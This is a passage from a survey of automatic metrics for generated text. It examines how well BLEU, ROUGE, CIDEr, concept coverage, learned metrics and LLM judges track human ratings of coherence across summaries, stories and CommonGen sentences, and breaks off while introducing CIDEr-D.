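The metrics tracked human ratings more closely when the output was bad. Correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 for utterances with low marks for informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 for the rest. One system produced "i but i but i but", which got bottom scores from both the raters and the metrics. The raters gave the top mark of 6 to another of its outputs, "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", but the overlap metrics, rescaled to run from 1 to 6, averaged 1.4 because the reference was "the donatello has internet".

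Low marks made up no more than 7% of the ratings on any question, so the metrics were weakest in the range of quality where most outputs fell. This weakness probably matters more now, since current models seldom write gibberish and developers mostly need to compare acceptable texts with good ones. But Novikova and colleagues didn't ask about coherence either, and a one-sentence answer about a hotel leaves little room for incoherence.

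### Coherence ratings for news summaries

The most direct evidence comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which collected ratings of news summaries produced by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Coherence meant that the summary should build from sentence to sentence into an organised whole and not be "a heap of related information". Consistency meant agreement with the facts in the article, fluency meant the quality of individual sentences, and relevance meant the choice of important content.

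The crowd workers seem to have given each summary much the same mark on all four questions, based on how much they liked it overall, and their marks barely correlated with the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues therefore tested the metrics against the experts' marks alone. They used 11 references per article, far more than most evaluations use, and calculated Kendall's τ at the system level, where metrics usually do best.

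| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Share of repeated words | −0.38 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.37 |

The metric chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words, and BERTScore compares words by their representations in a neural network, so synonyms can match. The metric in the last row measures how much a summary repeats itself, without comparing it to references.

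All three ROUGE scores in the table correlate less with coherence than with any other rated quality, as do most of the metrics in the study. ROUGE-1 ranks about 62% of system pairs in the same order as the experts, BLEU 56% and ROUGE-L 54%. With so few systems, a measure unrelated to coherence would reach a τ of about 0.37, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The results for BLEU and ROUGE are therefore compatible with no relation to coherence, although the same systems were enough to show a clear relation between ROUGE-1 and both consistency and fluency. Self-repetition and chrF just pass that threshold, but one or two of the 34 measures tested would be expected to do so by chance.

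Fabbri and colleagues attribute the poor result on coherence to the metrics' reliance on matching word sequences. They suggest that ROUGE does better on consistency because most of the systems copied heavily from the articles, and copied text is usually factually correct.

Individual systems show what the weak correlation means in practice. The ROUGE scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Expert coherence (1–5) |
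|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD-3 (first three sentences of the article) | 39.9 | 36.1 | 4.16 |
| Improve-abs | 39.9 | 37.3 | 2.28 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 40.6 | 38.1 | 2.38 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.2 | 38.2 | 2.73 |
| BART | 44.2 | 41.0 | 4.18 |

LEAD-3 and Improve-abs tie on ROUGE-1, but experts rated LEAD-3 almost two points higher on coherence. LEAD-3 copies three consecutive sentences by a journalist, so they follow from each other, but ROUGE doesn't measure that. Fast-abs-rl has a higher ROUGE-L than LEAD-3, possibly because its designers used ROUGE-L as a reward in training, but the experts found it far less coherent.

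BART, a large pretrained model, scores well on both ROUGE and human ratings of coherence. Systems like it probably account for much of the positive correlation between the two, because better models tend to choose better content and write more coherently. If so, ROUGE tracks coherence only through overall quality, and it does not predict coherence when a system is good at choosing content but poor at writing coherently, or the reverse.

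The references were also part of the problem. The experts rated the dataset's own reference summaries only 3.26 for coherence, well below LEAD-3, because many were bullet points joined into a paragraph. Similarity to such a summary is poor evidence of coherence, although ten of the 11 references used for the correlations came from another source.

### Coherence ratings for stories

Coherence is harder to achieve in stories than in news summaries, because the writer has to invent the events as well as connect them. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,056 stories written for 96 short prompts, with one story by a person and ten by different systems for each prompt. Three crowd workers rated every story from 1 to 5 on six qualities. For coherence, a 1 meant that the story made no sense at all, for instance because the setting or characters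 kept changing, and a 5 meant that it made sense from beginning to end. The human story for each prompt was the only reference for 72 metrics.

When different systems' stories for the same prompt were compared, a count of repeated three-word sequences had the strongest Pearson correlation with coherence ratings, at 0.38 in absolute value. BERTScore and chrF followed at 0.37, and no standard version of BLEU or ROUGE was among the top five. Counting repetition therefore outperformed BLEU and ROUGE on coherence in both summaries and stories. The count needs no reference text, and it probably works because the systems of the time often repeated themselves, so it may be of little use on current models.

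These correlations are less poor than they look, because the raters agreed only loosely about coherence. Their averaged rating had a reliability of 0.29, so by the usual formula no metric could be expected to correlate with it much above 0.54, the square root of 0.29.

Correlations are much higher at the system level, where scores are averaged over all 96 prompts. The best metrics for coherence, all of which compare neural representations, had Pearson correlations of about 0.88. However, nine of the ten systems had average human ratings for coherence between 2.86 and 3.31 and the tenth had 2.38, and a single outlier like that can raise a Pearson correlation considerably. Kendall's τ is less sensitive to outliers. The highest τ for coherence among the metrics in the paper's main comparison was 0.56, which means the metric ranked 35 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as the human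 ratings. Chhun and colleagues also found that correlations for coherence dropped markedly when they removed a few systems.

Results for the other qualities suggest that the metrics weren't measuring coherence in particular. A metric that did well on one quality usually did well on all. For individual stories, chrF had a correlation of 0.37 with coherence but 0.59 with complexity (how elaborate the story was). Story length predicted complexity almost as well as chrF did, which suggests that chrF partly reflects how much the system wrote.

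*RoViST* (2022), a smaller study of stories about sequences of photographs, reports that human coherence ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.05 with BLEU-1 (BLEU with single words only) and 0.20 with ROUGE-L. The coherence ratings correlated at 0.66 with how people ranked the stories, so readers evidently cared about coherence, which the metrics barely captured.

### Damaging coherence on purpose

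Comparing a metric's scores with human ratings of finished texts leaves it unclear which flaws affect the scores, because an incoherent story is often also repetitive, short or ungrammatical. The test by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by damaging good passages in nine ways that change only their coherence.

The 500 original passages, each 100 to 400 words long, came from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. A language model edited them to introduce contradictions, reverse causes and effects, break transitions between sentences or make the text drift off topic. Other edits used simple rules to shuffle sentences or words, repeat sentences, or mix in material from elsewhere. Each kind of damage came at several levels of severity. The language model also wrote harmless paraphrases for comparison.

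Metrics have different scales, so the researchers first measured how much each metric's score varies between two sets of ordinary human text. If the mean of those scores is $\mu_0$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma_0$, a raw score *s* becomes

$$z = \frac{s-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \Delta z = z_{\text{damaged}} - z_{\text{paraphrased}}$$

A metric detects a kind of damage if $\Delta z$ is reliably above zero, meaning the damage moves the score more than the most heavily rewritten paraphrases do. The table gives *z* at the highest severity.

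| Metric | Harmless paraphrase | Cause and effect reversed | Contradiction | Sentences shuffled | Other documents mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 35.9 |
| Word entropy | 2.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| MAUVE (GPT-2) | 27.3 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 44.9 |
| MMD (MiniLM) | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 62.5 |
| CHORD | 6.0 | 25.6 | 84.3 | 358 | 1,082 |

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and word entropy measures how varied its vocabulary is. MAUVE and MMD are based on neural representations, and CHORD is the researchers' own metric. Every metric in the table responds strongly when text from other documents is mixed in, but only CHORD distinguishes paraphrase from contradictions and reversed causes, which leave the vocabulary and most of the sentences intact.

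The experiment didn't include BLEU or ROUGE, but the same criterion is easy to apply to ROUGE-1 with the original passage as the reference. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the score because ROUGE-1 ignores word order, while a paraphrase scores lower because the words it replaces no longer match. ROUGE-1 would therefore do the reverse of what the test requires, penalising a harmless paraphrase but not the shuffling that damages coherence.

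CHORD shows that an automatic score can be sensitive to coherence. It uses a language model with 27 billion parameters, and it missed some kinds of damage when Liu and colleagues substituted certain models of about 8 billion. Smaller versions trained to imitate the large one still detected all nine kinds. CHORD scores only whole collections of text, so developers can't use it to find which passage is incoherent. Its rankings of text generators agreed strongly with people's judgements of whether the output made sense and seemed human-written, which is some evidence that it responds to more than artificial damage.

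### Learned metrics and LLM judges

Replacing exact word matches with neural representations doesn't by itself solve the problem. In the summary ratings by Fabbri and colleagues, BERTScore did slightly worse on coherence than ROUGE-1, with a τ of 0.21 against 0.25. S³, a metric trained on human ratings to combine several other scores, had a τ of about −0.03. For stories, however, Chhun and colleagues found BERTScore significantly better than BLEU and ROUGE on every quality except relevance to the prompt. *OpenMEVA* (2021), a benchmark of story metrics, found that metrics that don't use references were still poor at detecting incoherence across sentences.

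An LLM judge has the advantage that it can rate coherence directly. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the *SummEval* summaries on a five-level scale, given the source article and a definition of coherence. They measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On 320 summaries, alpha for coherence was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.59 for Qwen 3.5.

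Those figures aren't directly comparable with ROUGE-1's τ of 0.25, because the judges were tested on whether they gave individual summaries the same scores as the experts, and ROUGE-1 only on whether it ranked whole systems in the same order. Since the judges agreed fairly well with the experts on the harder task, they are very probably better guides to coherence than ROUGE. However, they agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, and on fluency both judges did worse than chance. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they called for no formatting problems and all the summaries in the dataset are in lower case.

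Haldar and colleagues then tried to predict the experts' marks from the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. A simple classifier trained on a few dozen features of these activations matched the experts' coherence marks with an alpha of 0.68, whichever model was the judge, so the activations contain more information about coherence than the judges' own marks do. But the classifier was trained on other summaries by the same 16 systems, so it may have partly learned to recognise which system wrote a text.

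LLM judges do much worse in some other settings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which lawyers and a model scored legal headnotes, the short summaries printed above a judgment. The correlation between their scores was 0.27 to 0.30 for concrete points, such as which articles of law the headnote mentioned, but 0.07 for clarity and coherence.

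An LLM judge's coherence score may also reflect other qualities of an answer. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge's coherence score correlated at 0.67 with people's overall rating of an answer but only 0.36 with their rating of its coherence. The judge's scores for correctness and faithfulness correlated much more strongly with human coherence ratings, at 0.90. The significance levels imply that each of these figures is based on about five data points, so the study gives a reason to check what a judge's labels measure but supports little beyond that.

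Comparisons that don't single out coherence generally favour LLM judges too. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that every LLM judge tracked human marks for answers to statistics questions far more closely than BLEU or BERTScore did. *The illusion of a perfect metric* reviews studies in which judges correlated better with human ratings than older metrics did, but the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely between methods. The review also lists weaknesses of LLM judges, including sensitivity to the wording of instructions and a preference for long answers.

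### Where BLEU agrees with people

BLEU and ROUGE sometimes track human judgement well. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.70, and ROUGE 0.68, with the overall grades that human reviewers, marking blind, gave to 45 solutions to legal problems. A good legal solution has to cite particular provisions and use fixed terms, which may make shared wording a better sign of quality than it is in a story. The result doesn't extend to legal text in general. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found correlations of about 0.05 to 0.25 between the same two metrics and human marks for the relevance of legal answers.

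The strongest case for BLEU comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train chatbots. Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers. Chang and colleagues first checked whether BLEU could replace one. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote, and had several language models write reference answers. They then used BLEU to pick whichever of the two original answers was closer to the references.

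| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction reports 75.6% for the larger reward model, but BLEU comes close to either figure. Much of the agreement doesn't require reading the answers, since picking the longer one gets 65.1%. BLEU scores about nine points higher than that, and the larger reward model 10 to 12 points higher.

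The result depends heavily on which model writes the references. Agreement was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from a model of half a billion parameters, which is worse than choosing by length. Agreement also fell when the references were much longer or shorter than the answers. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look different from each other.

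During training, a model wrote several answers to each request, and the training method reinforced those with higher BLEU than the rest of the group. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training with the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 45.9. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so the improvement came from BLEU and not just from further training. The gap between BLEU and the reward model was wider for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 33.8 with BLEU and 36.2 with the reward model.

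Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had often been unstable or made the writing worse. Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. They chose the 5,000 requests on which the model's BLEU was lowest before training, because these worked best. They also had to train Llama-3.1-8B on example answers before using BLEU as a reward, since its earlier training had probably included few instructions.

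According to the paper, BLEU worked as a reward because it gave higher scores to answers with correct facts and the right format. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English, and BLEU gave a higher score to the answer that, like the reference, had "6.1" and a heading for each language. A capable model already writes sentences that follow from each other, so a reward for the right content can improve its answers without measuring coherence. Fast-abs-rl, the summariser trained with a ROUGE-L reward, was built on a much weaker model that lacked this ability, and the experts gave it one of the lowest marks for coherence.

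An LLM judge scored all four benchmarks, so the researchers added a small human check. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model wrote which. One found the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Like Chatbot Arena users, they judged which answer was better overall and did not rate coherence separately.

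## Concept coverage

Coverage measures how many words of the concept-set a sentence contains. The sensible frisbee sentence, "the dog leaps to catch a frisbee thrown by its owner", has a BLEU score of 0 but gets credit under coverage for using all four words CommonGen requires. Coverage needs no references, so it doesn't penalize a sentence for describing a scene that no reference writer thought of.

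### Two definitions under one name

A coverage program first reduces every word in the output to its base form, or lemma, so that "thrown" becomes "throw" and "dogs" becomes "dog". It then looks for each required concept among the lemmas. Lin and colleagues take the share of concepts found in each output and average it over the test set. If $X_j$ is a concept-set, $L_j$ the set of lemmas in the output for it, and *M* the number of concept-sets, then

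$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|X_j \cap L_j|}{|X_j|}$$

Later evaluations use the same name for the share of outputs that contain every concept:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\,[X_j \subseteq L_j]$$

Here each output counts as 1 if it is complete and 0 if it isn't. The *CommonGen Leaderboard*, run by the University of Southern California's INK Lab, the group behind the task, now uses this stricter definition. So do *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) and *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*.

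Suppose one system had written the four machine sentences in the CommonGen table. Two of them omit "catch" and two are complete, so coverage is 87.5% by the first definition and 50% by the second. If all four had omitted one word, the figures would be 75% and 0%.

The difference matters even for good systems. T5-Large, the best model in the 2020 paper, had an average coverage of 95.29% on concept-sets of four or five words. The share of its sentences that contained every required word could be anywhere from about 76%, if each incomplete sentence lacked one word out of five, to about 95%, if each lacked all of them. The share is probably near the lower end, since a model trained for the task seldom leaves out every word. A coverage score from 2020 therefore has to be recalculated before it can be compared with a recent one.

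### Every word, but no plausible scene

CommonGen requires all the given words, so full coverage is necessary for a good output, but it is far from sufficient. The role-swapped sentence, in which a dog throws a frisbee and "his man" catches it, has 100% coverage, and so does the bare list "dog, frisbee, catch, throw".

One model in the 2020 results met the requirement to include the given words, but its output made little sense. The Levenshtein Transformer writes by repeatedly inserting and deleting words, and a version called ConstLeven is constrained to include the given words. The table compares both with larger pretrained models. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a candidate with those in the references. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

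| Model | Average coverage | BLEU-4 | SPICE | Ranked first by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein Transformer | 63.81 | 12.65 | 16.84 | not included |
| ConstLeven | 94.51 | 11.26 | 20.05 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 79.09 | 23.73 | 23.57 | 21.5% |
| UniLM | 89.19 | 30.73 | 27.43 | 21.0% |
| BART | 97.35 | 29.01 | 28.00 | 26.3% |
| T5-Large | 95.29 | 31.96 | 28.86 | 26.8% |

ConstLeven and T5-Large differ by less than one point in coverage but by almost nine in SPICE. For the words *hand*, *sink*, *soap* and *wash*, ConstLeven generated "a hand strikes a sink to wash from his soap". One human sentence was "The girl uses soap to wash her hands at the sink."

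The human ranking is better evidence than SPICE because SPICE is an automatic metric. Five graduate students compared the models' sentences for plausibility on 100 concept-sets that all the models had covered, so missing words can't explain why ConstLeven so rarely came first. GPT-2 omitted far more words over the whole test set, but the students preferred its sentences when both models had included all the required words.

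ConstLeven was much smaller than the other models and lacked their pretraining, so its result doesn't show that forcing words into a sentence makes it incoherent. Comparing the two Levenshtein models is a fairer test of the constraint. The constraint raised coverage by about 31 points and SPICE by three, while BLEU-4 fell slightly. At least some of the SPICE gain probably came from having more of the right objects in the sentence.

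Newer models can still write poor sentences even when they include the required concepts. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on sentences another model wrote in the voices of many invented people. It included every concept in 94.0% of its outputs, but an LLM judge rated those outputs at least as good as a human sentence only 20.8% of the time. The researchers found that fitting both the required words and a persona's background into the outputs made the scenes less plausible.

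Some programs now guarantee full coverage, meaning that the output includes every required word. In *TRIDENT*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025) use an automaton to record which required words have appeared. As the language model writes, the program blocks any continuation that would leave too little room for the remaining words. Since all such systems reach 100% coverage, the measure can't distinguish between them. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares two methods that both reach 100% on CommonGen but have BLEU-4 scores of 0.290 and 0.321. The gap shows that the methods write different sentences from the same required words, though BLEU is weak evidence about coherence.

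Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, explain how forcing a sentence to include certain words can put those words in a worse order. Grid beam search, a popular technique for doing this, keeps several partial sentences at once and compares those that contain the same number of required words. A partial sentence that has already used a rare word tends to have a lower probability than one that has used only common words, so the program discards it. Common words therefore come early and rare ones late, even where another order would read better. Papay and Klinger adjusted the comparison to account for the difficulty of the required words still to come, and their version found sentences to which the language model assigned a higher probability.

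### Checking the part of speech

A sentence can include a required word but use it as the wrong part of speech. *CommonGen-Lite*, a smaller version of the test from the Allen Institute for AI, labels each concept as a noun or a verb and checks whether the output uses it that way. One concept-set has the nouns *hat*, *pile* and *rock* and the verbs *knit* and *sit*. A Llama 2 model wrote about an old man who knits a hat while "piling up the ones he already has". The sentence covers *pile* but uses it as a verb, so it fails the check.

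| Writer | All concepts present | All with the right part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.00% | 98.11% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 97.44% | 91.78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.11% | 83.00% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.11% | 73.33% |

The check adds information because it widens the gap between people and models, but it can't detect implausible roles. For example, BART's sentence "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it" passes because "dog" and "frisbee" are nouns and "throws" and "catches" are verbs.

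It can also reject a reasonable sentence. Given *exercise*, *rope*, *wall*, *tie* and *wave*, one person wrote "A man in a gym exercises by waving ropes tied to a wall". Another described a gym owner tying up a rope so that people "could make a wave in it for exercise". The first uses *exercise* and *wave* as verbs and the second uses them as nouns, so at most one can pass. Lin and colleagues showed workers the parts of speech as hints, but kept sentences that didn't follow the hints if the sentences made sense.

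### Requiring a particular order

Sakai and colleagues made the task stricter in another way with Ordered CommonGen, a benchmark that requires the words to appear in a specified order. For *dog*, *catch*, *throw*, *frisbee*, the sentence "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" passes, but "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" does not. The researchers listed all 24 orders of each of 192 four-word concept-sets and put the resulting 4,608 lists into six differently worded instructions.

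They report coverage in any order, coverage in the specified order, and an ordered rate, which is the second figure divided by the first. These are the results for four of the 36 models:

| Model | Any order | Specified order | Ordered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.91% | 74.44% | 75.26% |
| GPT-4o | 96.70% | 53.34% | 55.16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.17% | 50.26% | 51.73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.10% | 23.56% | 26.15% |

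The paper defines the any-order coverage figure as the average share of concepts present, but later treats it as the share of sentences that contain every concept. The second reading is more likely, because only then is the ordered rate the proportion of those sentences that also have the concepts in the right order.

Llama 3.1 405B evidently responded to the instruction, since its ordered coverage was only about 19% without the words "in the specified order". Other models mostly kept to a natural order. With one of the instructions, Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for every order of *dock*, *dog*, *jump* and *water*. That sentence includes all four concepts but matches only one of their 24 possible orders, or about 4%.

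These models date from around 2024. In a smaller test with a single instruction, the reasoning model o1-mini reached 84.70% ordered coverage, compared with 43.27% for GPT-4o-mini, so current reasoning models probably score even higher.

Ordered coverage is a useful measure of whether a model follows instructions, but a poor measure of coherence. "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick" gets a perfect score for that list but describes no scene. Sakai and colleagues deliberately gave the models this sentence as an example to imitate. Llama 3.1 405B's ordered coverage rose to 87.79%, although most other models did worse and often wrote natural sentences instead. The study used neither human ratings nor an LLM judge. Its only measure of sentence quality was how predictable the output was to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so it can't show how many correctly ordered sentences made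 sense.

### Sentences that wrongly count as incomplete

Coverage can also penalize a good sentence. One concept-set in *CommonGen-Lite* has the verbs *demonstrate*, *sew* and *use* and the noun *machine*. The model Yi-34B wrote "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine." The LLM judge preferred this to the human sentence, but the program marked it incomplete, probably because the software treats "sewing" here as part of a noun, with the base form "sewing" rather than "sew".

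GPT-3.5 avoided the problem by writing "The tailor uses the sewing machine to demonstrate how to sew a straight line." The human reference also contains both "sewing machine" and "sew". Here the program gives a higher score for repetition that a careful writer might avoid.

Adjectives cause similar problems. "The knitted hat sat on a pile of rocks" doesn't count as using *knit*, but "the suspended rope" counts as using *suspend* in another example. Researchers writing about the task can be more lenient with compounds. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives "a snow-covered road" as an acceptable use of *snow*.

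CommonGen allows inflections of the given words but not synonyms or other substitutes, so a system that writes "puppy" for *dog* has broken the rules, and coverage correctly counts *dog* as missing. The result is misleading only if someone takes coverage as a measure of whether the scene contains the idea. For example, given *number*, *wear*, *shirt* and *run*, Llama 3.1 405B wrote about a runner motivated to go faster by "the large number on the back of my shirt". The runner is presumably wearing the shirt, but the word *wear* is missing.

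Asking for variety probably makes such omissions more common. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* found that coverage fell as the number of paraphrases rose. Some of the decline may come from synonyms and some from dropped ideas, which coverage can't distinguish.

### Multiplying coverage by quality

Since coverage doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense, recent evaluations combine it with a judgement of quality. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* multiplies the share of complete outputs by the share that win or tie when its LLM judge compares them with human-written sentences. The March 2026 paper uses this product to compare training sets for Llama-3.1-8B, including its own, CommonSyn.

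| How the training sentences were produced | Coverage | Wins and ties | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the voices of invented people | 94.0% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Several sentences per request | 90.5% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| After a short explanation of how the concepts relate | 95.0% | 43.4% | 41.2% |
| One at a time, with changing examples | 90.9% | 53.1% | 48.3% |
| CommonSyn, a selection from the previous three | 94.5% | 47.3% | 44.7% |

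Multiplying a model's two results gives it little credit for coverage alone. The persona-trained model scores 19.6% this way, whereas averaging would give 57.4%.

Multiplication also changes how much each improvement is worth. If coverage is *c* and the win-and-tie rate is *q*, small changes in them alter the product by approximately

$$\Delta(cq) \approx q\,\Delta c + c\,\Delta q$$

For the model trained on sentences written after an explanation, an extra percentage point of wins and ties adds 0.95 points to the product, about twice the 0.43 points added by an extra point of coverage. Differences in coverage are still large enough to reverse the order of two models in the table. Training on several sentences per request gives the higher win-and-tie rate, 44.6% against 43.4%, but a lower product because its coverage is lower.

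Because the two results are separate averages, their product would equal the share of outputs that are both complete and at least as good as the human sentence only if missing a word made no difference to the chance of a win or tie. That share could be anywhere from 35.1% to 44.6% for the model trained on several sentences per request, and from 38.4% to 43.4% for the model trained with explanations. The ranges overlap, so the published averages can't show which model met both conditions more often, but counting those sentences directly would.

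AI2 multiplies three figures: coverage, the part-of-speech score, and the share of wins and ties. In its published examples, every sentence that misses a concept also fails the part-of-speech check, so the product penalises the same omission twice. The judge is also instructed to prefer sentences with all the concepts, which may add a third penalty.

False misses can change the order of closely ranked models. On AI2's leaderboard, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has more wins and ties than the June version (50.78% against 50.44%) but a lower overall score (44.08 against 45.11). The percentages correspond to 900 comparisons, and the November version has ten more incomplete outputs. If those ten were false misses like "sewing machine", crediting them on both checks would raise its score to 45.14, just above the June version's.

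## CIDEr: weighted agreement with many references

Coverage only checks whether the required words are present, so the CommonGen paper also reports CIDEr and SPICE. CIDEr is computed entirely by comparing n-grams, so the paper's claim that both metrics assess the associations between concepts "instead of n-gram overlap" can't be literally true of CIDEr. It differs from BLEU and ROUGE in giving more weight to rare n-grams and in averaging over all the references.

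Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to evaluate image captions. The name stands for Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation, where the consensus is how most people describe a given picture.

### Weighting and comparing n-grams

A CIDEr program reduces every word to its stem, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It lists the n-grams of one to four words in the candidate and in each reference, and gives n-gram *k* in sentence *s* the weight

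$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, $|I|$ is the number of images in the test set, and $d_k$ is the number of images with at least one reference that contains the n-gram. The first factor measures frequency in the sentence and the second rarity across images. The combination, called TF-IDF, comes from information retrieval.

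In a test set of 1,000 images, a word that appears in the references for every image has a rarity weight of log(1) = 0, so matching it adds nothing to the score. A word that appears in the references for 10 images has a weight of log(100), or about 4.6. The word "a", which accounted for over half of BLEU in the tests by Caglayan and colleagues, therefore adds almost nothing to CIDEr.

The weights of all the n-grams of one length form a vector, a list with one number per n-gram. The program compares the candidate *c* with each of the *m* references by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors are proportional and 0 if they have no weighted n-grams in common:

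$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert\mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}, \qquad \text{CIDEr}(c,S)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S)$$

An unmatched n-gram in either sentence lengthens that sentence's vector and lowers the cosine, so the score reflects both precision and recall.

CIDEr takes an ordinary average over the four lengths, so having no matches at one length doesn't reduce the whole score to zero as it does in BLEU. In *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022) scored the caption "A baseball player is swinging his bat to hit the ball" against five human captions of the same photograph. Its BLEU score is practically zero, but its CIDEr score is 1.05, compared with an average of about 1.4 for the best captioning systems of the time.

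### Consensus and the triplet test

Averaging over the references favours captions that resemble most of them. Suppose one candidate copies one of five references exactly and shares nothing with the other four, while a second has a similarity of 0.3 to each. The copy scores 0.2 and the second candidate 0.3, although BLEU would give the copy a perfect score. Vedantam and colleagues also tried using only the similarity to the closest reference, but this agreed slightly less well with human judgments.

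They measured agreement with a new test in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one of an image's reference captions and two candidate captions, but not the image, and chose which candidate was closer to the reference. Three workers judged each triplet of sentences, and the researchers repeated the question with the same two candidates for every available reference. The candidate that won most of the triplets was the consensus choice, and a metric was correct if it gave that candidate the higher score.

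The test needed far more references than existing datasets had. PASCAL-50S has 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs, and ABSTRACT-50S has 50 for each of 500 clip-art scenes. In a pilot with up to 100 references per image, accuracy was still rising at 50 references for ROUGE-1 and for CIDEr with single words. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of caption pair from PASCAL-50S, using 48 references. METEOR, a translation metric, matches stems and synonyms as well as exact words.

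| Metric | Two human captions of the image | One from another image | Human and machine | Two machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 64.8% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 63.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 66.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 64.4% |
| METEOR | 65.2% | 99.3% | 96.4% | 67.7% |
| CIDEr | 71.8% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 72.2% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. CIDEr clearly leads on the two hardest kinds of pair, including pairs of machine captions, the comparison developers care about most. But it does worst at telling human captions from machine ones. Removing the rarity weights lowered its accuracy considerably, so they account for part of its lead.

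These results are good evidence that CIDEr measures similarity to a typical caption. They are much weaker evidence about coherence, because nobody asked the workers whether a sentence made sense, and the captions taken from other images made sense but described the wrong picture. Vedantam and colleagues also stress that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". When they showed workers the image and asked for the better description, the workers often preferred a sentence longer than the consensus choice.

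The references were unusually uniform. The researchers asked for descriptions that other people would also be likely to give, and their instructions showed an example rejected because others probably wouldn't describe the scene that way.

### CIDEr-D and its scale

A developer who tries to raise a metric's score may find sentences that score well but that people judge to be poor, which Chen and colleagues call gaming. Repeating words that are likely to match can raise the original CIDEr score in this way. Vedantam and colleagues therefore proposed CIDEr-D, which COCO's evaluation server adopted:

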